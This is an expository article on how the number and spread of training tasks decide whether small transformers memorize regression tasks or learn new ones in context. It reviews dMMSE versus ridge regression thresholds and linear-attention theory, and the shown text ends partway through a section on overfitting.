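# How the diversity of training tasks decides whether transformers memorize tasks or learn in context

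## Two ways for a transformer to do well on the same training data

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to work out a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. People rely on it when they put a few solved cases into a prompt and ask a language model to solve the next one. It appears in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, even though their designers do not build it in. A transformer can also do well on its training data by storing the training tasks in its weights and using them to answer. Researchers have trained small transformers on artificial data where both solutions work, to find out which one training produces. The outcome depends on the number of tasks in the training data, how those tasks are distributed and how long training lasts.

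### Transformers and how they learn

A language model reads training text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. For text, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, averaged over all positions. Over many batches of sequences, an optimizer nudges the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, in the direction that lowers the loss. When the data are numbers instead of words, the model outputs a number and the loss is the squared difference between that number and the correct one, but neither loss includes a term that specifically rewards learning from examples.

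Each position in a transformer's input sequence has its own vector, a list of numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them, so later layers can still use the output of earlier ones. The running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, credits this picture to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention layers as moving information between positions, and feedforward layers, or MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), as processing the information at each position separately. A transformer can therefore use earlier examples only through attention. MLPs often retrieve stored facts as well, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

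Many training runs also apply weight decay, which pulls each weight slightly towards zero at every step. If two settings of the weights predict equally well, weight decay favours the one with smaller weights.

### Tasks, contexts and two things called memorization

In these experiments, a task is a rule linking inputs to outputs that holds throughout a single input sequence. It may be a regression vector (the coefficients that turn an input into a number), a set of labels for images, or a Markov chain (a table of probabilities for the next symbol given the current one). The context is the examples or symbols the model receives before it makes a prediction. In in-context learning, the model works out the task from the context, while in in-weights learning it relies on associations stored in its weights during training, such as a fixed label for each class of image.

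The word "memorization" covers two different behaviours here, and only one of them ignores the context.

Task identification is the kind of memorization that matters in regression. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression tasks defined by a finite set of vectors. The memorizing predictor stores all the vectors and uses the context to infer which one applies. It compares each vector with the examples, gives more weight to those that fit better, and predicts with the weighted average. In linear regression, this is called the discrete minimum mean squared error (dMMSE) estimator. The generalizing predictor is the best one for new tasks drawn from the distribution that produced the training tasks. For linear tasks with Gaussian coefficients, this is ridge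 regression, which is least-squares fitting with a penalty on large weights.

The two predictors can give very different estimates, even in a toy case. Suppose the training set holds only two tasks, y = 2x and y = −x, with noise of variance 0.25 on y. When the true rule is y = 2x and the context gives one example, x = 1 and y = 1.9, the memorizing predictor estimates a slope of 2.00. Ridge regression, which doesn't use the stored tasks, estimates 1.52, further from the true slope of 2. If the true rule is instead y = x, which is not in the training set, and the example is x = 1 and y = 1, the memorizing predictor estimates 1.99, and more examples of the same kind move its estimate closer to 2. Ridge regression estimates 0.80 after one example and 0.98 after ten.

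Label recall is the other behaviour. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight images with their labels, then a ninth image for the model to label. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, and each class kept its label throughout training. A model could find a matching image in the context and copy its label, or it could rely purely on in-weights learning, memorizing the label of every class and ignoring the eight pairs.

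Swapping the labels in the context separates the two behaviours. A predictor that identifies tasks responds to the swap, though it can only move towards another task it has stored, while a predictor that recalls labels gives the same answer as before. The memorizing predictor for regression adapts to its context without any change of weights, so in a loose sense it learns in context. But it cannot handle new tasks, which is the ability Raventós and colleagues mean when they write that in-context learning emerges. Some authors apply the term more broadly, to any improvement in prediction that comes from a longer prompt. Singh and colleagues add that the line between in-context and in-weights learning is often blurred, because in-context learning can also draw on stored information.

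In the regression experiments, every sequence has new inputs and noise, and only the task vectors recur. Neither behaviour is therefore overfitting in the ordinary sense of memorizing particular training examples. The memorizing predictor would get a top score on a routine test with held-out sequences from the same tasks.

### Where the question came from

GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, prompted the question of whether a model learns new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognizes tasks it learned in training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it by placing solved examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt before an unsolved one. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Brown, Mann and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3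 was learning from scratch or recognizing familiar tasks. They suspected that the answer varied by task: unscrambling words looked like new learning, whereas the ability to translate must have come from the training text.

A precise version of the recognition view came a year later from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. (*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation; others have since likened in-context learning to gradient descent, among other things.) In their model of text, each document has a hidden "concept" that fixes how its tokens follow one another, through a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token from each. A biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A network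 that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt, its prediction is an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Each further example in the prompt is evidence about which concept the prompt uses. If the concepts are distinct enough, the weight on every wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, until the average depends only on the right one. Prompts differ from training documents because they join independent examples, with unnatural jumps between them. Xie and colleagues proved that prediction still approaches the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, if each example gives more information about the concept than the jumps obscure. The proof assumes that the prompt's concept is one of the training concepts.

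They then trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept, when the training text contained every possible transition between tokens but no concepts, and when the prompts came from concepts outside the training set. So in this setting the networks did only task identification. Five concepts is very few, however, so the experiment is a poor guide to what networks would do with thousands.

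Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on a new task in every sequence. Each task was a linear function of 20 variables with randomly drawn coefficients. With 500,000 steps of 64 sequences each, training covered 32 million different functions. They then tested the transformer on new functions, scaling the error so that always predicting zero would score 1. Its error was 0.02 after 20 examples of a function and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the best possible method for this noiseless problem, reaches zero error after 20.

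Garg and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the network was looking up the nearest stored function. They calculated that the closest of the 32 million training functions would leave an error of around 0.2, hundreds of times what they observed. A blend of many stored functions could come closer, but finding the right blend from the examples amounts to solving the regression problem. They also ruled out a search for similar inputs, because the network still closely matched least squares when all the example inputs lay in one region of the space and the query almost always lay in another. The same approach worked for sparse linear functions, small neural networks and decision trees.

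These results do not contradict those of Xie and colleagues, because the training problems differ in whether each sequence has a fresh task or one from a finite set. When every task is fresh, the training distribution is the full distribution of tasks, so the memorizing and generalizing predictors are identical and the training objective requires a general method. With a finite set, the two predictors differ. Garg and colleagues took a first look at this case. They still saw some in-context learning when they restricted training to 1,000 functions, and with 10,000 the error was close to that of the unrestricted network. Using the best of those 10,000 functions would have left an error of about 0.5. The network had therefore learned a method that worked on tasks outside its training set, though its training objective did not require one.

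### Three meanings of "the same loss"

The claim that memorizing and generalizing solutions achieve the same loss, so something else must decide between them, can mean three things, each true in different experiments.

Two solutions may share an objective, which means only that training minimizes the same formula for both. They may also reach the same value of that formula, called the loss, or make the same predictions on the training data, for example by choosing the right label every time. Solutions with equal loss can still differ in how well they learn in context. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, transformers with 12 and 16 layers both reached a validation loss of 1.33, with in-context accuracies of 81.2% and 84.7%. This is weak evidence of a difference because the uncertainty ranges of the accuracies overlap. The difference is clearer with an LSTM, an older type of network that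 reads its input one token at a time. It had the same training loss as both transformers (1.31) but an in-context accuracy of 95.8%.

In regression with a finite set of tasks, only the objective is the same. Let m be the average value of y given the context, taken over the training tasks in proportion to how well they explain the examples. For any predictor f,

expected (f − y)² = expected (m − y)² + expected (f − m)²

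The memorizing predictor is m, so it has the lowest possible expected loss, and any other predictor's expected loss is higher by its average squared distance from m. Ridge regression is always some distance from m, because the memorizing predictor's estimate is an average of stored vectors and so lies in the region between them, while ridge estimates can fall anywhere. The memorizing predictor therefore has strictly lower expected loss than ridge regression for every finite set of tasks, however large.

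The memorizing predictor's advantage can still be tiny. Before the first example, ridge regression predicts zero, while the memorizing predictor uses the average of its stored vectors. With D coefficients per task and M tasks drawn from a standard normal distribution, ridge regression's squared error is higher by D/M on average. For eight coefficients and 32,768 tasks, the difference is about 0.00024, compared with unavoidable noise of 0.25 in the main experiments of Raventós and colleagues.

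In the image classification sequences that Singh and colleagues used, copying the label from the context and recalling it from the weights both give the correct answer, so the two strategies share an objective and can make the same predictions on the training data. Their losses can still differ, because the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, while 0.999 gives a loss of 0.001. Training can therefore keep shifting a model from one strategy to the other long after it has stopped making mistakes.

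A trained system does not always compute the predictor with the lowest training loss, although people usually infer that it does because training minimizes that loss. In regression, the inference holds for small sets of tasks but fails for large ones. Raventós and colleagues found that beyond a certain number of training tasks, transformers settle close to ridge regression even though a solution with lower loss exists. A falling loss also does not mean that an ability will last. In the image experiments, in-context learning appeared and then faded while the loss kept improving. In both settings, the training loss alone would have misled an observer, and only tests on tasks outside the training set showed what the model had learned.

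## Linear regression: the number of training tasks at which behaviour changes

In linear regression, the best memorizing predictor and the best generalizing predictor both have exact formulas, so Raventós and colleagues could compare a trained transformer's predictions with each. They varied the number of training tasks, up to about a million, and found that the effect of extra training data reverses between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Extra data moves the transformer towards the memorizing predictor below this range, but towards ridge regression, the generalizing predictor, above it, even though the memorizing predictor would still have a lower training loss.

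### The training problem

Before each training run, Raventós and colleagues drew M regression vectors, each with eight coefficients, from a standard normal distribution. These M vectors were the only tasks in the training data. To make each sequence, they picked one vector w uniformly at random, drew 16 inputs of eight standard normal numbers each, and computed each output as y = w·x plus noise of variance 0.25. The noise is small, since w·x has a variance of about 8.

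The transformer reads the inputs and outputs in order and predicts each output from everything before it. A single sequence thus contains 16 regression problems with the same w, ranging from one with no examples to one with 15. The training loss is the squared error averaged over all 16 predictions.

The main model uses the GPT-2 architecture, with 8 layers, 128-dimensional vectors at each position and two attention heads per layer. It trained for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences in all. This total was the same for any number of tasks, so the model trained on about two million sequences per task with 64 tasks, but only about 3,900 per task with 32,768.

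After training, they tested each model on new sequences from the training tasks and on sequences from new tasks drawn from the same normal distribution. They measured the model's error in both tests. They also measured its distance from each reference predictor, defined as the average squared difference between the two sets of predictions, divided by the number of dimensions. The distance is more informative than the error because two predictors can be equally accurate on average but make different predictions in individual cases.

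### The two reference predictors

Both predictors estimate w from the examples and then apply the estimate to the new input. The dMMSE estimate is a weighted average of the stored vectors:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−Eₗ / 2σ²)

Eᵢ is the total squared error that the stored vector wᵢ would make on the examples so far, and σ² is the noise variance. A vector with a larger error gets exponentially less weight, and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. Before the first example, every weight is 1/M.

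The ridge estimate is:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Each row of X is an example input, y lists the example outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Without the σ²I term, this would be ordinary least squares, which has no unique answer when there are fewer examples than coefficients. The extra term guarantees a unique answer and shrinks it towards zero, strongly when there are few examples and very little when there are many.

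The two formulas come from one calculation. The best prediction is the average of y given the context, which here equals the new input multiplied by the average of w given the context. Bayes' rule supplies that average once there is a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible w before any examples arrive. A prior that splits its probability evenly among the M stored vectors gives dMMSE. With a standard normal prior, the log probability of w given the examples is, up to a constant,

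−|y − Xw|² / 2σ² − |w|² / 2

This expression is quadratic in w, so the distribution is normal and its mean is at its peak. The derivative is zero there, which means (XᵀX + σ²I)w = Xᵀy, and solving for w gives ridge regression.

A one-dimensional case shows how more context affects each predictor on a new task. Suppose the training set contains only the slopes +1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the new task has slope 0.4. For simplicity, let every example in the context be x = 1, y = 0.4. After n examples, ridge regression estimates the slope as 0.4n / (n + 0.25). For dMMSE, each example gives an error of 0.6 under slope +1 and 1.4 under slope −1, so it multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by exp((1.96 − 0.36) / 0.5), or about 25.

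| Examples | Ridge estimate | dMMSE estimate | Odds of +1 over −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 25 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 600 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 360,000 to 1 |

The predictors agree before the first example and diverge as more are added. Ridge regression's estimate approaches 0.4, while dMMSE's approaches 1. dMMSE weights the stored slopes only by how well they fit relative to each other, and it cannot give weight to a slope outside the stored set. The slope +1 fits these examples badly, but −1 fits them worse, so more context makes dMMSE put more weight on +1, even though it is the wrong slope.

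### From dMMSE to ridge regression

With up to about 64 (2⁶) training tasks, the transformer's error on those tasks closely matched dMMSE's, which is the lowest possible, but its error on new tasks was much higher than ridge regression's. As the number of training tasks rose beyond 64, the transformer's error moved away from dMMSE's and towards ridge regression's on both training and new tasks. It became better than dMMSE on new tasks and worse on the training tasks.

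Some of this convergence would happen to any predictor, because for any fixed context the dMMSE estimate converges to the ridge estimate as the number of training tasks, M, goes to infinity. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) note this in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Ridge regression is therefore nearly optimal when M is large enough.

In eight dimensions, though, 32,768 vectors are too few to approximate the normal distribution well. By a rough calculation, the nearest stored vector is about 0.9 away from a typical new one. A predictor that picked that vector would have a squared error of about 0.8 on top of the noise, more than three times the noise variance. Raventós and colleagues found that with this many training tasks, dMMSE still did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, while the transformer did about as well as ridge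 regression. The transformer's success therefore cannot result from the training set approximating the normal distribution well.

Ridge regression has a higher error than dMMSE on the training tasks, and the gap depends on the position in the sequence. Before the first example, there is almost no gap. By the last prediction, 15 examples are nearly always enough to identify the right vector among 32,768, so the error of dMMSE is little more than the noise variance of 0.25. Ridge regression must estimate eight coefficients from the same 15 noisy examples, which by a rough calculation puts its error about 0.3 above the noise variance. A transformer that behaves like ridge regression could therefore reduce its training loss substantially by behaving like dMMSE instead.

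### Why the crossover defines the threshold

The transformer's performance changes smoothly with the number of tasks, so any threshold chosen from these error curves alone would be arbitrary. An intermediate error is also ambiguous, because a model with 4,096 training tasks could still be approaching either dMMSE or ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by training on more data from the same tasks. They raised the batch size from 256 sequences to 512 and then to 1,024, and kept the number of steps at 500,000. With up to 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384), the extra data brought the models closer to dMMSE, and from 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks it also moved them away from ridge regression in both tests. With 2¹⁵ tasks (32,768) or more, it brought them closer to ridge regression in both tests, although one would expect more training on a fixed set of tasks to bring any model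 closer to dMMSE.

The threshold is the number of tasks at which extra training data stops moving the model away from ridge regression on new tasks and starts moving it closer. It is estimated by plotting the model's distance from ridge regression on new tasks against the number of training tasks, once for batches of 256 and once for batches of 512, and finding where the two curves cross. For the main model, they cross between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks.

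Raventós and colleagues also use this definition to infer that the change from dMMSE to ridge regression would become a sudden jump with infinitely many sequences per task. Extra data pushes models on either side of the crossing in opposite directions, so the change becomes steeper as data increases. Physicists similarly infer a sharp transition in an infinitely large system when a gradual change becomes steeper in small systems of increasing size. In the regression experiments, the amount of data per task corresponds to system size. The inference extrapolates from a few doublings of the data, so the sudden jump is less certain than the finding that extra data has opposite effects on either side of the crossing.

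A model trained on fewer tasks than the threshold can still be fairly good at new tasks, and with a thousand tasks the transformer already beats dMMSE on them. But below the threshold, training on more data from the same tasks makes the model worse at new ones. Raventós and colleagues therefore conclude that in-context learning of new tasks requires both more data and more varied data.

Classifying models only by their final behaviour, without the test of extra data, gives different numbers. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) describes a rerun of the same regression problem with eight dimensions and the same noise. Its final models agreed with dMMSE up to 2⁶ tasks, with ridge regression from 2¹² tasks, and with neither in between. These figures confirm the overall pattern in other training runs, but they depend on how long each model trained, so they are not a competing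 estimate of the crossover. Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with a noise variance of 0.125 and found that models trained on intermediate numbers of tasks first approach ridge regression and then specialize towards dMMSE.

Comparing batch sizes gives some evidence that the crossover is not only due to models with more tasks seeing each task less often. When the batch size rises from 256 to 512 sequences, a model with 2¹⁴ tasks goes from about 7,800 sequences per task to 15,600, and it moves away from ridge regression. When the batch size rises from 512 to 1,024, a model with 2¹⁵ tasks goes through the same range, but it moves towards ridge regression. The same increase in practice per task therefore has opposite effects on the two sides of the threshold. Practice per task could still explain the crossover, however, because a model may need more practice on each task when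 it has more tasks to store.

### Tests for undertraining

A larger batch adds data, but it also makes each weight update less noisy, which could itself affect what the model learns. Raventós and colleagues therefore kept the batch size at 256 and doubled the number of steps to 1 million, and the curves crossed in the same place. They also compared three schedules with the same total number of sequences, using batches of 128 for 1 million steps, 256 for 500,000 and 512 for 250,000. The final models behaved the same way at every number of tasks, so at least within this range, the amount of data matters rather than the batch size itself.

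Models above the threshold might have been at an earlier stage of the same process, and might have turned towards dMMSE with more training. To test this, they used a small model with 4 layers and 64-number vectors, which takes less compute to train for a long time. Its threshold is lower, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. They trained it for up to 2 million steps with batches of 512, eight times the data of the standard run. The threshold was the same whether they doubled the data or multiplied it by eight. In the longest run, a model with 2¹² tasks saw about 250,000 sequences from each task and still did not turn back towards dMMSE.

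The course of each training run gives further evidence. With few tasks, the model's distance from ridge regression first shrinks, then grows as the model moves towards dMMSE. Raventós and colleagues call the point where the distance is smallest the early-stopping time, because stopping there gives the model closest to ridge regression. For most task counts up to 2¹⁰, this time was proportional to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks. Doubling the number of tasks therefore multiplied the early-stopping time by only about 1.4. On this trend, going from 2¹⁰ to 2¹² tasks should have multiplied it by about 1.9.

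Beyond 2¹⁰ tasks, this pattern no longer held. The distance to ridge regression kept shrinking until the end of the 2 million steps, well past the point at which the rule predicted it would start to grow. Models above the threshold also had learning curves very similar to those of a model that received a new task in every sequence, and they reached similar final accuracy. This abrupt change counts against undertraining as the whole explanation, because one would then expect the turn to come gradually later as the number of tasks grew.

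### Tests for a blurred memory

Another possibility is that the transformer memorizes its tasks imprecisely. If it cannot store tens of thousands of vectors exactly, each may be slightly blurred, which would help with new tasks near the training tasks.

Raventós and colleagues tested the transformer on tasks between the ones it trained on by blending pairs of training vectors, following a path from one vector to the other. The average of two random vectors is usually shorter than either, so they rescaled every blend to the average length of the pair. The midpoint of the path is usually far from any training task. With 2⁵ training tasks, the transformer matched dMMSE along the whole path and did worse than ridge regression at the midpoint. With 2¹⁰ tasks, it did better than dMMSE at the midpoint but worse than ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ tasks, it was as good as ridge regression even at the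 midpoint, while dMMSE still could not solve these blended tasks.

They also built a blurred version of dMMSE. Its prior replaces the M exact training vectors with M small normal distributions, one centred on each vector, with the same variance in every direction. They tuned this variance to give the best results on new tasks, an advantage the transformer does not have. The blurred version beat ordinary dMMSE, but the transformer beat the blurred version from 2¹³ training tasks onwards.

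This comparison rules out one simple kind of blurring, in which every training vector stays in place and gains some spread. The combined distribution is then always wider than the normal distribution that produced the tasks. A predictor that also shrank the stored vectors towards zero could correct for this and might come closer to ridge regression. The comparison also does not rule out a blurred memory in models trained on fewer than 2¹³ tasks, where the transformer did not perform better.

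Raventós and colleagues also compared the models' weights. Averaging the weights of two networks often does no harm if they have learned similar solutions, but usually gives a network that performs badly if they have not. The loss barrier between two networks is the loss at their averaged weights minus the mean of their separate losses. For each number of tasks, the researchers trained four small models that differed only in which tasks they received, and did the same for models with a new task in every sequence. They then measured the barriers between the two groups, using the training loss for the finite set of tasks.

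The barriers were large below 2¹³ tasks and small from about 2¹³ upwards. Models trained on many tasks also had weights closer to those of the models trained on unlimited tasks. Since all the models started from the same initial weights, this is evidence that training on a large finite set of tasks leads to the same region of weight space as training on unlimited tasks. It is weaker evidence about whether ridge-like solutions exist only in that region.

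For the small model, the tests place the change at different numbers of tasks, spanning about a factor of eight. The early-stopping rule holds only up to 2¹⁰ tasks, the effect of extra data reverses between 2¹¹ and 2¹², and the loss barriers become small around 2¹³. A model trained on 2¹² tasks is above the threshold by definition, yet a large barrier still separates it from the models trained on unlimited tasks. All the tests show a change in this range, but they measure related properties rather than a single event at a precise number of tasks.

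### Dimension, weight decay and model size

The threshold depends on the regression problem. Raventós and colleagues raised the number of dimensions from 8 to 16 and then 32, doubling the number of examples each time and increasing the noise to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. They also used a larger model, with 12 layers and vectors of 256 numbers, because the 32-dimensional problem is harder for the network.

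| Model | Dimensions | Threshold (number of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, 64-number vectors | 8 | 2¹¹ to 2¹² |
| 8 layers, 128-number vectors | 8 | 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ |
| 12 layers, 256-number vectors | 8 | roughly 2¹⁴ |
| 12 layers, 256-number vectors | 16 | roughly 2¹⁵ |
| 12 layers, 256-number vectors | 32 | roughly 2¹⁶ |

In the largest model, the threshold is proportional to the number of dimensions, at about 2,000 tasks per dimension. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024), a mathematical study of a simplified transformer, uses this ratio of tasks to dimensions as its measure of diversity. The threshold grows slowly compared with what dMMSE would need. Halving the typical distance between a new task and the nearest stored one takes about 2ᴰ times as many stored vectors in D dimensions, which is 256 times as many in eight dimensions and about four billion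 times as many in 32.

With 2²⁰ training tasks, which is above the threshold at every dimension tested, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression, while dMMSE fell further behind as the dimension grew. This contrast is hard to explain if the transformer works by covering the space of tasks with stored examples. However, three dimensions and rough estimates of the threshold are weak evidence for a linear law, and the trend could change in larger problems.

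Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay over three orders of magnitude and found that each increase lowered the threshold, so models generalized after training on fewer tasks. Above the threshold, however, models with more weight decay stayed further from ridge regression, the optimal method. The main experiments showed a threshold even without weight decay, which led Raventós and colleagues to suggest that something in ordinary training has a similar effect, though they did not identify it.

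Larger models can have higher thresholds. In the small model, adding layers or lengthening the vectors raised the threshold, as expected if memorizing more tasks requires more capacity. In the main model, longer vectors made no difference. The table also shows about the same threshold in eight dimensions for the 12-layer and 8-layer models, although they were trained with different learning rates. Capacity therefore seems to limit the threshold only up to a point, after which something else does. The number of tasks needed for in-context learning thus depends on the model. For the same eight-dimensional problem, the threshold differs by a factor of about eight between the small model and the main one.

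### What "non-Bayesian" means

Raventós and colleagues use "non-Bayesian" in their title to mean that the transformer's predictions are not those of Bayesian inference with the training tasks as the prior. Ridge regression is still the exact Bayesian answer for a standard normal prior. Xie and colleagues had explained in-context learning as inference over the concepts in the training data, and the regression results support that account when there are few tasks. The account fails above the threshold, because the transformer behaves as though it had a prior over all possible vectors, although the training data contain only a finite set.

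Tens of thousands of training tasks, each a random vector, reveal the average, the spread and much of the shape of the wider distribution they come from. Raventós and colleagues repeated the experiment with coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which produces more values near zero and more extreme values than a normal distribution. Ridge regression is no longer optimal for such tasks, so they used a transformer trained on unlimited Laplace tasks as the reference. The threshold again lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ training tasks, and above it, extra data improved performance on new tasks. The reversal therefore also occurs for tasks where ridge regression is not the best method.

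One can also apply the Bayesian account to training itself. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) treat training as Bayesian inference, with the memorizing and generalizing predictors as the competing hypotheses. This is compatible with the result of Raventós and colleagues, who argue only against a prior made up of the training tasks.

### How far the regression result goes

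A transformer that matches ridge regression on normally distributed tasks may not carry out ridge regression in general. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), a 12-layer transformer trained on least-squares problems with five unknowns did badly when the distribution of target values changed, while gradient descent, a standard algorithm for such problems, handled the same change. The "new tasks" in the regression experiments are new vectors drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, so a transformer can succeed on them without being able to solve every linear problem.

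Training time also limits the evidence, since all of it comes from finite runs. Raventós and colleagues point out that the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also declined during these runs. In the 2-million-step runs, it rose for the first 250,000 steps and then fell steadily to zero. The weights could hardly change late in training, so a slow drift towards dMMSE would have had little chance to appear. Longer runs at a constant learning rate would test for this drift more directly.

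Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the generalizing solution is an underfitted version of the memorizing one, and that how closely the training tasks follow a normal distribution matters more than how many there are. On that view, a model above the threshold would still memorize its tasks if trained long enough, and the threshold would mark where memorization becomes too slow to see in a practical training run.

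## What makes a set of training tasks diverse

The number of training tasks doesn't show how the tasks relate to one another. A thousand regression vectors that point in nearly the same direction make a narrower training set than a thousand that point every way, and a thousand random vectors cover eight dimensions far better than eighty. Researchers have therefore also measured diversity by the number of tasks per dimension, the width of the region the tasks come from, and the directions they span. The amount of diversity a model needs to learn in context looks very different under each measure. A simplified transformer needs about one task per dimension, while the largest transformers of Raventós and colleagues needed about 2,000 per dimension. Differences in what each model can memorize and which new tasks each test contains explain much of this disagreement.

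### One task per dimension in linear attention

In ordinary attention, the network scores how well the vector at the current position matches the vector at each other position. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving positive weights that add up to 1. The output is a weighted average of information from the other positions. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights, which makes the model simple enough to analyse exactly.

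*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* does this for a single layer trained on linear regression with a finite set of tasks. After some simplification, the model's estimate of the task vector is

ŵ = A · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ + b · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ²

Here n is the number of examples in the context, and the model learns the matrix A and the vector b during training. The average of yᵢxᵢ is a noisy estimate of the inputs' covariance matrix times the task vector. If A is the inverse of that matrix, the first term recovers the task vector more accurately as the context grows. Ridge regression computes a new inverse from each context, whereas linear attention uses the same A for every context.

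The training tasks affect the model through A. Suppose the inputs are standard normal, so that the average of yᵢxᵢ is the task vector plus noise. Leaving b aside, with unlimited training sequences the best A is approximately

A = S(S + cI)⁻¹

where S is the average of wwᵀ over the training tasks and c is the variance of the noise, which shrinks as the context grows. In a direction where the training tasks vary a lot, A passes the estimate through almost unchanged. In a direction where no training task has any component, A multiplies the estimate by zero. With M tasks in D dimensions and M smaller than D, at least D − M directions are empty in this way, and the model discards whatever part of a new task lies in them. Once M reaches D, random tasks fill every direction.

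The exact result fits this picture. The theory measures generalization by the model's error on new tasks minus its error on the training tasks. This gap is zero for ridge regression, which does not use the training tasks. For linear attention with very long contexts and very many training sequences, the gap is proportional to 1 − M/D, the share of directions that the training tasks leave empty, when M is smaller than D. It is zero when M is larger. With contexts of ordinary length, the gap has no sharp corner at M/D = 1, but in simulations in 100 to 140 dimensions it still fell steeply from about that point. For large M it shrinks in proportion to D/M, while the gap for dMMSE falls far more slowly. Parts of the derivation are not rigorous, so the result rests partly on its agreement with simulations.

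*How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion earlier for the same kind of model. It proved that, at a fixed context length, a single layer of linear attention needs only a small number of independent training tasks to come close to optimally tuned ridge regression on new tasks. Its bound guarantees that a certain number of tasks is enough, while the later theory predicts the whole error curve, including where there are too few tasks.

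### Why this is not the threshold in full transformers

Linear attention cannot compute dMMSE. Repeatedly doubling all the outputs in any context leaves the dMMSE estimate in the region between the stored vectors. In linear attention, the first term of the estimate doubles each time and the second quadruples, so the estimate grows without limit. Although a linear attention model can store which directions its training tasks occupy, it cannot store the tasks and choose among them.

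In the earlier example with training slopes +1 and −1, more context drives dMMSE towards the wrong slope, 1, when a new task has slope 0.4. Linear attention trained on the same two slopes would instead approach 0.4 in long contexts. It could handle any other slope too, because the two training tasks already span the one-dimensional space of slopes.

In eight dimensions, linear attention needs about eight tasks, whereas the main transformer of Raventós and colleagues changed its behaviour between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. The two numbers measure different things. Below one task per dimension, linear attention fails because training never required it to use some of the directions. A full transformer trained on a thousand tasks in eight dimensions has seen every direction many times, but more training still moves it towards dMMSE. Linear attention also never stays at a higher training loss than it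 could reach, since it has no memorizing solution that would beat the general one by much when tasks are plentiful. This theory therefore has no counterpart to the puzzling part of the regression result, that transformers stay near ridge regression although dMMSE would give a lower loss.

One experiment in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* seems to conflict with this reading. It tested a small nonlinear transformer, with two blocks of softmax attention and MLPs, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The gap between new and training tasks approached zero at slightly less than one task per dimension, thousands of times fewer tasks than Raventós and colleagues found. But the models' internal vectors were only one number longer than the task vectors. The models also trained repeatedly on a fixed set of 10D² sequences, which is 64,000 in 80 dimensions, compared with 128 million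 fresh sequences in the main regression experiment. With so little capacity and data, a model may have no gap simply because it has not memorized its tasks. A single measurement of the gap also cannot replace the test of extra data that Raventós and colleagues use to define their threshold.

### Overfitting to sequences and memorizing tasks

In two solvable models from 2026, the number of tasks is easily confused with the amount of data. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) derives the exact course of training for a single layer of linear attention. In its main example, the tasks have ten dimensions and each sequence has 100 examples. Training on ten sequences brought the training loss close to zero but raised the loss on new tasks, while training on 100 sequences lowered both.

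Bai and Huang call the number of sequences the task diversity, because every sequence in their data has its own task. With ten tasks, the model therefore trains on only ten sequences and predicts one output in each. It has 110 adjustable weights that affect its prediction, so a great many settings fit all ten outputs almost perfectly, and most of those settings are useless for predicting an eleventh. Unlike the memorizing predictor for regression, this model overfits in the ordinary sense. It would fail even on a new input for a task it had trained on, because it trained on only one output for that task.

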